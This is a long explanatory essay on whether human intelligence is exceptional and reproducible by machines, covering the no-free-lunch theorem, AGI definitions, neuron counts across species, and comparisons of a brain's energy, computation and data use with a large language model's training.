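A rough count supports this. A grid of 100 squares, each black or white, can form 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10³⁰. A rule that sorts these pictures into "yes" and "no" can put each picture in either group, so there are about 2 to the power 10³⁰ possible rules. A generous estimate is that 10¹⁷ binary digits are enough to describe every connection in a brain. Brains can then differ in at most 2 to the power 10¹⁷ ways, so they can embody at most that many rules, which is an extremely small fraction of the total.

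The count applies equally to machines, because no data centre has close to 10³⁰ digits of memory. It is also little evidence about useful abilities, because nearly all of those rules have no pattern and can only be stated by listing all 10³⁰ answers. LeCun himself says in the interview that, by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random. Failing to learn a random list is hardly a blind spot, since there is nothing in it to understand.

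### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem is a related result about learning. David Wolpert published a version for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search in 1997. In the learning version, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over every possible rule, with each rule counted equally.

A tiny example shows why. Suppose there are only four inputs, written 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a rule labels each of them "yes" or "no". There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. A learner sees the labels of the first three inputs and has to guess the fourth. If the three labels are "no", "yes" and "yes", exactly two of the sixteen rules fit:

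| Input | Label the learner sees | "At least one digit is 1" | "Exactly one digit is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | no | no | no |
| 01 | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| 11 | ? | yes | no |

Whether a learner guesses "yes" or "no", it is right under one rule and wrong under the other. There are eight possible sets of three labels, and each leaves two rules that disagree about the fourth input. Any method is therefore right for exactly eight of the sixteen rules, the same average result as flipping a coin.

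LeCun takes the theorem to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, and therefore that no intelligence could be completely general. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to reject definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They object for the same reason to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which includes all computable environments.

This result depends on counting all the rules equally. Suppose the world contains only rules that ignore at least one of the two digits, such as "always yes" or "yes if the first digit is 1". There are six of these, and each produces a different set of labels for the first three inputs. A learner designed for these rules can use those labels to identify the rule and get the fourth label right every time. The trade-off is that it gets the fourth label right for only two of the other ten rules, but those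 rules never occur in this world.

The real world is also full of regularities. Objects persist when nobody is looking at them, the same physical laws hold in different places, and tax forms and letters use much the same grammar. The theorem rules out a learner that does well at every conceivable task, but it allows one whose expectations suit these regularities to do well at an enormous range of tasks. How broad a learner's abilities can be in our world is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't help to answer.

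LeCun's point about search is a better argument for specialising. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, based on the idea that a machine that can recognise a solution can find one by searching. But the number of possibilities usually grows extremely fast as problems get larger. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through ten cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and with twenty cities he has about 60 million billion. Yet by 2006, mathematicians using a program written specially for this problem had found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. The program succeeded because it exploited facts about distances and routes that would be useless for, say, translating poetry.

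### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills rather than by a checklist of skills, which they think nobody could ever finish.

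They argue that specialized AI systems will usually outperform general ones, so the AI that predicts how proteins fold should not also be the one that folds laundry. Training one network on several tasks can help if the tasks have something in common, but it can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for the network's capacity and the network does worse on each. AlphaFold succeeded with a design and training data aimed only at predicting protein structures.

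DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero used a single learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and it beat a leading specialised program in each. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. So the method was general across these games, but each trained network was specialised. People may be similar, in that a surgeon can't do a plumber's job but could have learned plumbing instead of surgery.

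The proposal usefully separates learning from performance, which Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence does not. It also identifies an ability that researchers on the other side of the dispute still find missing. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, but he said they still lacked the ability to learn from experience.

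As a replacement for AGI, though, the definition changes less than it seems to. A system that could learn to beat people at anything they can do would be general in the usual sense, and it would more than meet Hassabis's standard. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise other definitions for using human abilities as a yardstick, but theirs does the same. They also admit that they have not said what makes a task useful. Even speed of learning is ambiguous, because it can be measured by time or by amount of practice. AlphaZero overtook the best existing chess program after about four hours of training, but it played millions of games in that time.

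### Cao on what neurons do

Functionalists think a mental state is defined by what it does, so they are usually the least concerned about what a mind is made of. In *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao argues that functionalism gives them less freedom over materials than they suppose, because a thing's function limits what it can be made of, and neuroscientists keep discovering more functions in the brain.

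Besides adding up incoming pulses and sending out their own, neurons release and absorb many chemicals, some of which drift to cells they aren't directly connected to, and they respond to temperature and blood supply. A silicon device like the one in Chalmers's story could easily replace a neuron that only handled pulses. But each further requirement narrows the options. Many devices can catch mice, but one that also had to find them, clean itself and live on what it caught would be a lot like a cat. Similarly, the more a neuron's job depends on its chemistry and timing, the fewer materials can do it.

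A functionalist could reply that a computer can simulate the chemistry, which is true, but timing may also be part of the function. A simulated neuron whose output is perfect but an hour late can't replace a real one in a working brain. This strengthens Kelly's point about real time, because the argument follows from functionalism itself rather than from a general suspicion of silicon.

How much this matters depends on which details contribute to intelligence and which only keep the cell alive. Artificial neural networks are some evidence that intelligence doesn't need many of these details. Their units do little more than add and multiply numbers, yet the networks translate languages and solve olympiad problems. Cao's argument gives a functionalist good reason to doubt that the networks have human mental states, but someone who wants a proof or a translation doesn't need them to.

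### Hinton's mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton has described a trade-off between energy and copying. A digital computer drives its transistors hard enough that each gives an unmistakable 0 or 1. This uses a lot of power, but it lets any other computer run the same program and get the same result. Hinton calls such computation immortal because, if a machine breaks, its owner can load the program and everything it has learned onto another one.

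In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton proposed giving up the separation between software and hardware. In an analogue device, a voltage can represent a neuron's activity, and how easily a wire conducts can represent the strength of a connection. The current through the wire is then the product of the two, and currents add together where wires meet, so the circuit multiplies and adds using very little energy. But cheap analogue parts vary, so each device would have to learn to use its own quirks. The connection strengths it learned would be useless in any other device, and its knowledge would be lost when it broke. Hinton calls this "mortal computation" and thinks it may be the only way to run a network with a trillion connections on a few watts.

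A mortal device could still teach a new device by showing it answers to many questions, which the new one could learn to imitate, much as people teach one another. This is slower than copying a file. A thousand identical digital models can each study different material and then pool the changes to their connections, so every copy benefits from what all of them studied. Hinton said in 2023 that this advantage might make digital intelligence better than biological intelligence.

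Mortal computation was a research proposal, and Hinton's paper tested a learning method suited to it only on small problems. Still, the proposal shows that the phrase "only computation" can hide physical differences. A brain and a data centre might run equivalent computations, but the brain would use little power and be impossible to copy. Scott Aaronson values people partly because nobody can copy them, and on Hinton's account that may be the trade-off for running on so little power.

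### Griffiths on human limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton University, traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to three limits. Each person has one lifetime to learn in, one brain to compute with, and only slow channels, such as speech, for passing on what they know.

He argues that familiar human abilities are solutions to the problems these limits create. People have to learn quickly from few examples because life is short. They break big problems into parts because a brain can't work through everything at once. They developed language, teaching and institutions because they can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. Linguists estimate that speech conveys about 39 bits a second, so someone who talked nonstop for a year would convey roughly 150 megabytes, which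 a computer can copy in about a second.

Machines have much looser limits than people. Engineers can train a model on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, add more processors, and copy the trained model exactly. A model that can train on a million examples has little need to learn from only a few. Griffiths therefore expects machines to be intelligent in a different way.

This explains the differences better than Kelly's appeal to wet tissue, because it is based on the problems a mind has to solve and would apply to a mind made of anything. It also suggests how the differences might shrink. Robots can't collect real-world experience as fast as a language model can read, and companies have to pay for electricity, so engineers also have reasons to want machines that learn from less experience and use less energy to think. Language models may also pick up some human habits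 from text that people wrote under human limits.

### Do the limits on brains apply to data centres?

Kelly asks what evidence there is that human intelligence isn't already at the maximum. Kaura answers by listing the limits on brains. A brain has to fit through the pelvis at birth and get its energy from food. A larger one would also give off more heat and have longer connections between its parts. Smaller neurons would shorten the connections, but cortical neurons are already near the size at which they start to fire at random. These limits come from animal biology, not from the nature of reasoning.

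A data centre can far exceed these limits. A fast nerve fibre carries signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes around 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light in a glass fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time. Kaura's reply succeeds on this question, because the best possible thinker is very unlikely to fit within the limits of primate birth and diet.

Other limits apply to every thinker, and one of Kaura's readers, who has a background in statistics, mentioned two. Sorting a million items by comparing pairs takes roughly 20 million comparisons, however clever the sorter. And a fixed amount of noisy data contains only so much information. After a hundred tosses of a coin, for example, nobody can estimate its bias to better than about five percentage points either way, and halving that error takes four times as many tosses. Kelly adds that many experiments can't be hurried,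 because living cells take time to grow. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist may still have to wait two years to find out whether a drug helps mice live longer.

People face these limits too, so they don't protect the human lead. But they will probably make machine superiority uneven. A machine could be overwhelmingly better at problems limited by calculation or memory, and only slightly better at those limited by missing evidence. Data centres also have their own limits, such as power supply, heat removal and traffic between chips. Engineers can relax these by spending more, which nobody can do for a brain, but they then have to show that the result is worth the money.

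## Whether the human brain is exceptional among brains

Engineers can give a machine more parts and memory than any brain, but this helps only if intelligence depends mainly on scale. Comparing people with chimpanzees is one way to test that idea, because their brains have the same basic layout as ours, yet chimpanzees don't do algebra. Scaling up a simple learning system looks promising if people differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons. But if people have a mechanism that chimpanzees lack, a bigger machine might never acquire it, and engineers may have to find it.

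If the human brain differed from an ape's only in scale, that would still be only modest encouragement for building intelligent machines. Evolution started with an ape's brain that could already recognise faces, remember where fruit grew and plan a route through the trees, and engineers may not have anything as good to start from.

### Counting neurons

For years, neuroscientists repeated that the human brain has 100 billion neurons, but the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel could find no study behind the figure. Neurons are hard to count in place because some regions pack them far more tightly than others. She and Roberto Lent therefore developed a method that turns the brain into soup. They grind a piece of tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves each cell's nucleus whole, and then:

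1. They stain the nuclei and shake the liquid until it is uniform.
2. They count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope and multiply up to the whole volume.
3. They add an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and measure what fraction of the nuclei have it.

If 50 millilitres of liquid contain 8 million nuclei per millilitre and half of the nuclei have the protein, the piece contained 200 million neurons.

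In *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012), Herculano-Houzel reports that the human brain has an average of 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells, about what one would expect in a primate brain of its size. Brain mass increases with the number of neurons at different rates in different groups of animals. It is roughly proportional to Nᵃ, where N is the number of neurons and a is about 1.5 in rodents and about 1 in primates. With ten times as many neurons, a rodent brain is more than thirty times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger, while a primate brain is only ten or eleven times as heavy. A rodent with a 1.5-kilogram brain would have about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human number.

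In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) doubts the figure of 86 billion neurons because it comes from four male brains, a sample so small that the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Lent's group later used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Nobody has explained the difference. Lent (2025) still defends the original figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. Even the lowest of the nine counts, 62 billion, is nearly twice the 33 billion that Herculano-Houzel predicted for a gorilla, so humans still seem to have more neurons than other apes. The claim that humans have exactly the number expected of a primate is less secure, since such a wide range would fit many predictions.

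There are other signs that the human brain is an enlarged version of an ordinary one. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, it is large mainly because its fast fetal growth continues into infancy, which required changes to only a few regulatory genes. By the same account, the brain of the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, has changed more from that of early mammals than ours has.

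### Elephants and whales

Elephants and whales have bigger brains than people, so many scientists used to judge brains by their size relative to the body. A human brain is about seven times as heavy as expected for a mammal of our weight. But by that measure capuchin monkeys should outperform gorillas, and they do worse. Herculano-Houzel proposed that the number of neurons matters instead, and predicted in 2012 that people have more than any other animal.

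That prediction failed for the brain as a whole. In 2014, her group counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. Nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer that researchers associate most closely with reasoning, had only 5.6 billion. Humans still have the most cortical neurons, according to her group's figures, including those she gave Neuroscience News in *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*.

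| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.5 kg | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion |

Switching to the cortex after seeing the elephant's cerebellum looks a little convenient, so a count in a new animal is a better test. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) put the whale's cortex at 3.2 billion neurons. Earlier researchers, who sampled thin slices of tissue, had estimated about 13 billion for the minke whale and over 37 billion for the pilot whale. The new count fits the theory, but it comes from half of one whale's brain, and Herculano-Houzel was among the researchers. Nobody in her group has recounted the pilot whale. If 37 billion turned out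 to be right, humans would not have the most cortical neurons, and the number of cortical neurons would explain much less.

### The case for greater capacity

Neuron counts can't show what people do with the extra neurons. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that people can store more information than other animals, and pass more of it between memory, attention and learning, in a given time. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which credit human success to one new ability, such as grammar or guessing what others think. They say that an adaptation for grammar wouldn't explain toolmaking, and that these theories can't all be right about which ability was crucial.

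Cantlon and Piantadosi's evidence includes a simple puzzle. The subject sees three wooden objects, two of them alike, and finds food by tipping over the odd one. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy, and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. Cats and raccoons still performed at chance after 4,800. Evolution is very unlikely to have prepared any species for a puzzle with wooden objects, so they take the results as a sign of general learning ability.

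The children, however, had spent years learning words like "different" and playing sorting games. A special mechanism for grasping abstract relations would also make them faster, so we can't tell from the trial counts alone whether capacity or such a mechanism gave them the advantage. People's advantage is also less clear on some memory tests. After a year of practice, chimpanzees remembered the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people did, though they did worse than people when there were six.

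Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how more memory could lead to a new kind of thinking. A learner who can hold only three items might see A, B, A and never notice that the full sequence, ABAB, repeats. Using a computer model, they found that very short sequences generally have no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner would memorise them. Rules become useful once memory extends beyond four or five items.

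Computer science has a similar case. A machine checking that a string just repeats "ab" needs to remember only the last letter. A machine checking that a run of a's is followed by equally many b's has to count them, which takes more memory as the string gets longer. A machine with too little memory can therefore handle only the simplest class of patterns, however fast it is. But this result is about memory that grows with the length of the string, while an ape's memory and a person's are both fixed. It shows that a difference in degree can become a difference in kind, but not that this happened in our ancestors.

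For a more direct comparison, researchers taught a child and a bonobo to use a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months, then tested both over nine months, starting at age two. The child's average utterance grew from about 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much longer sentences than he produced, and could tell "put some water in the coke" from the reverse. He had trouble with requests for two things at once, such as peas and sweet potatoes. This pattern looks more like limited memory than a complete lack of grammar, though the evidence comes from one animal.

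### The case for a break in reasoning

In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), the psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue that Charles Darwin was wrong to call the difference between human and animal minds one of degree. They accept that our bodies and brains are continuous with those of other animals, but they think only people can reason systematically about relations between relations, for example by seeing that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its kennel.

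The standard test shows a sample, such as two circles, and offers a choice between two pairs, such as two squares or a triangle and a star. The two squares are correct because they match each other, as the circles do, even though they don't look like the circles. In 2001, Joël Fagot and colleagues taught two baboons a version with sixteen pictures in each display. The baboons learned to match one display of identical pictures with another, even when the pictures were new to them.

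Further trials suggested that the baboons were relying on how varied a display looked. Entropy measures this variety, and for k different pictures in equal numbers it is log₂ k. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4. A baboon could pass by matching one uniform display with another, without comparing the individual pictures. With only two pictures, the entropy is 0 or 1, so this cue is much weaker. Penn and colleagues argue that animals' apparent successes with relations have explanations of this kind.

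Later evidence suggests that the break is less sharp. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite findings that crows and their relatives matched relations of shape, colour and size, and that chimpanzees succeeded after learning tokens for "same" and "different". Children under four also tend to fail at such matching unless someone gives them a word for the relation. A defender of the break could reply that tokens make the task easy, since the chimpanzee need only match one token with another. But people may use words in the same way, and the human advantage would then come partly from learning so many of them.

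I think the animal evidence favors the capacity theory, but only slightly, because capacity is hard to measure, as Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge. Unless someone can measure capacity separately from success at the tasks it is supposed to explain, a defender can attribute any failure to insufficient capacity.

The gap between humans and other animals may also look like a break because the species that would have filled it are extinct. Suddendorf (2008) makes this point in a reply to Penn and colleagues, and considers it premature to reduce the difference to one trait. Herculano-Houzel estimates from the size of fossil skulls that the australopithecines, early relatives of ours who walked upright, had 27 to 35 billion neurons, that *Homo erectus* had about 62 billion, and that Neanderthals were within the modern human range. If these species were alive, people might find it much harder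 to say where human reasoning starts.

A break between humans and other animals would also not necessarily put human intelligence beyond machines. Penn and colleagues describe the human ability as approximating a "physical symbol system", Allen Newell's term for a system that builds and rearranges symbols by rules. Ordinary computers already do this. If Penn and colleagues are right, there is no reason to think the ability is beyond machines, though engineers might need to add such a mechanism to a learning system or train one that acquires it.

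### What children learn from other people

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested a third possibility, that humans' main advantage is in learning from one another. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities, the children and chimpanzees succeeded about 68 per cent of the time, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children scored about 74 per cent and the apes about half that.

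This is hard to reconcile with the capacity theory, which predicts a human lead on every kind of task. Its defenders can answer that two-year-olds haven't yet developed their full capacity, and that learning by watching is demanding because the learner can't control the pace. The comparison may also be skewed because the experimenters were human, so only the children were learning from their own species.

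The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success to what Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) calls a shared "cultural brain". People pass on what they know and others improve it, so over generations a community develops techniques that no member could have invented alone. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) argues that human brilliance comes more from sharing information than from innate brainpower. One of Henrich's examples of the limits of individual intelligence is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate a local fern called nardoo without the preparation that the Yandruwandha people used to make it safe, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

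People may also have had the brains for writing long before they invented it. According to *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, the marks that hunter-gatherers carved in Central Europe could have encoded about as much information as the earliest proto-cuneiform, the forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia. Proto-cuneiform appeared about 35,000 years after those carvings, a little over 5,000 years ago. If the carvers already had the necessary brains, the invention of writing presumably depended on social changes, perhaps the growth of towns with grain to record.

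Society can't be the whole explanation, because the bonobo with the keyboard had human teachers from infancy and still didn't learn to talk as a child does. Neither a person without a society nor a society of bonobos would ever have come up with calculus. Humans seem to be exceptional in having both a culture worth learning and brains able to learn it.

A language model starts with much of what literate societies have written down. This suggests that engineers need only build a learner that can absorb the products of human culture, not reproduce its whole history. Knowledge that nobody wrote down is harder to obtain. A model trained on Burke's library would have had no more information about nardoo than he did. A culture grows only if some of its members test and improve what they inherit, so a model that only absorbed writing would lack half of what Henrich describes.

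### Crows and octopuses

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* cites research in which crows and their relatives solved problems about as well as chimpanzees. New Caledonian crows also make hooked tools for catching insects. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has around 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds roughly to our cortex. This is close to a monkey's total but only about a fifth of a chimpanzee's, so the number of neurons can't be all that matters. Their arrangement, or the short distances between them, may matter too.

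Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared developing brains in chicks, mice and geckos. Birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing what they see and hear, but the neurons in them form at different times and in different regions. The researchers concluded that the two groups evolved these circuits separately. This suggests that similar circuits can evolve by different routes, but the study deals with the senses, so it doesn't show that reasoning evolved twice in the same way.

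Octopuses have about 500 million neurons, most of them in their arms, and their line split from ours more than 500 million years ago. In a 1992 experiment by Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto, octopuses that had watched another octopus choose between a red ball and a white one usually attacked the ball of the same colour. Most octopuses live only a year or two, largely alone, and never meet their parents, so they can hardly owe their problem-solving to the long childhood and rich culture that seem so important in people.

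These animals show that useful intelligence doesn't require a mammal's cortex. This should encourage anyone hoping to build intelligence from a different design, though all of these animals still use living neurons.

Humans are the only lineage we know of that has developed science, and in that lineage a large cortex, skilled hands, language, cooking and large cooperative groups all came together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the possibility that this combination is unique even if each trait exists elsewhere. With only one case, we cannot tell whether science would have developed without one of these traits, or how likely it was to develop at all. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* questions the assumption that human-like intelligence is so exceptional that it needs its own explanation.

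### What a large brain costs

Most animals have little intelligence, however useful it may be, partly because neurons need so much food. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in both mice and people, so the 86 billion in a human brain use about 516, roughly a quarter of what the body needs. The 60 billion or so neurons that people have gained since their orangutan-sized ancestors need an extra 360 kilocalories a day, which an ape eating raw plants would struggle to find.

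Herculano-Houzel suspects that no primate could eat enough to support both a large body and a large number of neurons. Gorillas can weigh more than people, but their brains are about a third the size of ours. In her account, our ancestors overcame this limit partly by cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and releases more of its energy. Cooking would explain how they could support a larger brain, but not why it was worth the extra food.

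Childhood is also a burden, because human babies are among the most helpless of any species and adults have to feed and protect them for years. Scientific American's *Does a Newborn's Helplessness Hold the Key to Human Smarts?* describes Celeste Kidd and Steven Piantadosi's theory that this helplessness also made humans more intelligent. In their account, helpless babies need clever parents, clever parents need large brains, and babies with large brains have to be born earlier and more helpless. Other researchers dispute the theory. A long childhood also gives children time to absorb a culture, so some of the burden may bring a later benefit.

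Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without it, and cyanobacteria for billions. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself. Klotz concludes that general intelligence is unproven as a survival strategy and may even be a liability. He concedes that people have spread across every continent, and that birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates.

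His comparison is uneven because horseshoe crabs are a family of species and *Homo sapiens* is one species. Primates as a group have lasted more than 55 million years. He also picks his unintelligent examples from the survivors. Trilobites had no general intelligence and died out, as did the great majority of species that ever lived. His more cautious claim, that 300,000 years is too short a time to establish the long-term value of intelligence, is hard to dispute.

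The demands of a large brain matter to engineers mainly as an explanation of why human-like intelligence is so rare. If extra neurons usually do an animal more harm than good, evolution would seldom produce a large brain even if the design were simple. Computers don't have to forage or raise young, so the rarity of intelligence among animals is weak evidence that it is hard to build.

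## What it costs a machine to match a person

An animal's intelligence has to be worth the food it takes, while a machine's requires electricity, chips, training data and money. If nobody could afford to build and run a machine that thinks like a person, human intelligence would be reproducible in principle but not in practice.

One way to estimate the resources a machine needs to match a person is to compare a 20-year-old's brain with Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known and has estimated how much electricity and computation it used.

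### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so by the age of 20 a brain has used about 3.5 megawatt-hours. (Herculano-Houzel's 516 kilocalories a day is closer to 25 watts, which would make it 4.4.)

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours. It starts from 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chip, which draws up to 700 watts. It then roughly doubles the total for the other hardware in the building, adds 20 per cent for cooling and power losses, and takes three quarters of that because data centres seldom run at full power. By this estimate, the training used as much energy as nearly 90,000 human brains use in 20 years. Epoch warns that the estimate is very uncertain because xAI's public statements are often vague.

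But a brain can't be raised without a body, and the rest of the body uses about three times as much energy as the brain. Including it brings the ratio down to roughly 20,000. A child also needs a heated home, a school and a bus to get there. Epoch's figures imply that the United States uses about 81 megawatt-hours per person per year for all purposes, so training Grok 4 used as much energy as about 190 Americans use in 20 years. This comparison understates Grok 4's energy use, because the American figure counts all the fuel people burn while the Grok 4 figure counts only electricity. Gas turbines burn two or three units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity, so counting fuel on both sides would give several hundred Americans. The brain figure is the right one for judging how efficient the organ is, but the American figure is closer to the energy it takes to produce an adult who can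 do a job.

### Computation

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the brain's tasks. He measured this in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A rough version of his main method is to multiply the brain's 10¹⁴ or so synapses by about one signal a second per synapse and ten operations to imitate each signal, which gives 10¹⁵ operations a second.

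After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. He warned that the numbers "should be held lightly" and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

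Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second a brain gets through about 6 × 10²³. Epoch puts Grok 4's training at about 5 × 10²⁶, some 800 times as many. The ratio depends heavily on which of Carlsmith's figures one uses:

| Operations per second that would match a brain | Total over 20 years | Grok 4's training as a multiple of that total | Brain's operations per unit of energy, compared with Grok 4's training |
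|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | about 80,000 | about the same |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | about 800 | about 110 times as many |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | about 8 | about 11,000 times as many |

If the true figure were 10²¹, a brain would do more than a thousand times as much computation as Grok 4's training took. Choosing another model would change the ratio less. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would lower the middle ratio from 800 to about 240.

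Running a trained system takes much less computing power than training it. Epoch's figures imply that each H100 did about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second while training Grok 4, so two would slightly exceed 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour. If that figure for the brain is right, hardware that can do as much arithmetic as a person's brain costs about $4 an hour to rent, less than the minimum wage in many countries.

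A machine would still need enough memory, fast enough connections and, above all, the right software, which Carlsmith thought might be very hard to create. Engineers now get that software through training, which takes far more computation than running it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network took about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train.

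### Data

Language models are trained on far more words than any child hears. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, set its limit at 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the start of adolescence. Meta reported training its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, so the models were trained on some 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many as a child has heard by that age.

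Children also see, and Yann LeCun often argues that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain at least as much raw data as the largest language models are trained on. But much of that data is repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without any of it, so sight probably doesn't explain how children learn from so few words.

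Chen and colleagues accept that language models learn less efficiently than children but deny that this makes the models less intelligent. They say that a chess player who took ten years to become a master is just as good as one who took one year.

Elisa Freschi, a reader, thought this reply missed the scale of the difference. She thought the easiest explanation was that a baby can recognise a pattern, whereas a language model learns only through the sheer amount of data. David Duffy replied that nobody denies children learn from much less data, but asked whether this makes the two processes incommensurable. A third reader, Joshua Harris, called the gap in data strong evidence that they are.

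Chen and colleagues are right about finished skills. A correct proof is no worse because its author read a whole library first. Freschi's explanation also offers a false choice, because a system can recognise patterns and still need an enormous number of examples to find them. But the chess example works less well if intelligence includes the ability to learn new things, as Goldfeder and colleagues propose. If both masters took up shogi, one might learn to play it well in a year and the other in ten. Where few examples exist, as with a rare disease, a learner that needs many may never learn at all. Trained models partly make up for this by picking up new patterns from a few examples in a conversation, although they usually lose them when it ends.

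### Does evolution belong in the account?

Children may learn quickly because they inherit brains that evolution has already adapted for learning. If so, perhaps the comparison should include hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution, which would make the resources used to train Grok 4 look small.

The human genome limits what evolution can have passed on to us. It has about three billion letters, each one of four chemicals, so it can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is far too little to record everything our ancestors experienced. But it could hold a good design for a learner, including the expectations about the world that the no-free-lunch theorem implies any successful learner needs.

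Whether to count evolution depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the purpose is to judge how hard it is to find a design for a mind, evolution's search is relevant, but so are the AI companies' failed experiments. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the final training run took less than a quarter of the computing that each of three AI companies used for research and development. Evolution would also count toward the machine's total, because people with evolved brains wrote the text the models learned from. If the purpose is to estimate what the next mind will require, evolution and the failed experiments should both be left out, because neither has to be repeated.

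### One training run, many users

A model also needs to be trained only once. Training produces a file that anyone who holds it can copy, while a newborn has to learn to talk from the beginning, however well educated the parents are. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. If Grok 4 had as many, the energy used to train it would come to about 310 watt-hours per user, which a brain uses in less than 16 hours. Epoch estimates that the training cost $490 million, which would be 49 cents per user.

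But a model with a billion users doesn't do the work of a billion people, because many users ask only for something small, such as a recipe. Counting only training energy, Grok 4 would have to do the work of nearly 90,000 people for as long as it stays in use to match the energy efficiency of human brains. Companies often replace a model within a year or two, whereas an adult may work for forty, so the model would have to do more work each year to match what those people do over their careers.

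A chatbot needs little energy to answer a question. Ostrovsky estimates that a free one uses about 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in under two minutes, and most people would need longer than that to write a few good paragraphs. AI agents use much more energy than chatbots because they read longer inputs, work for longer and produce more text. In mid-2026, all the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts, compared with about 160 gigawatts for eight billion human brains.

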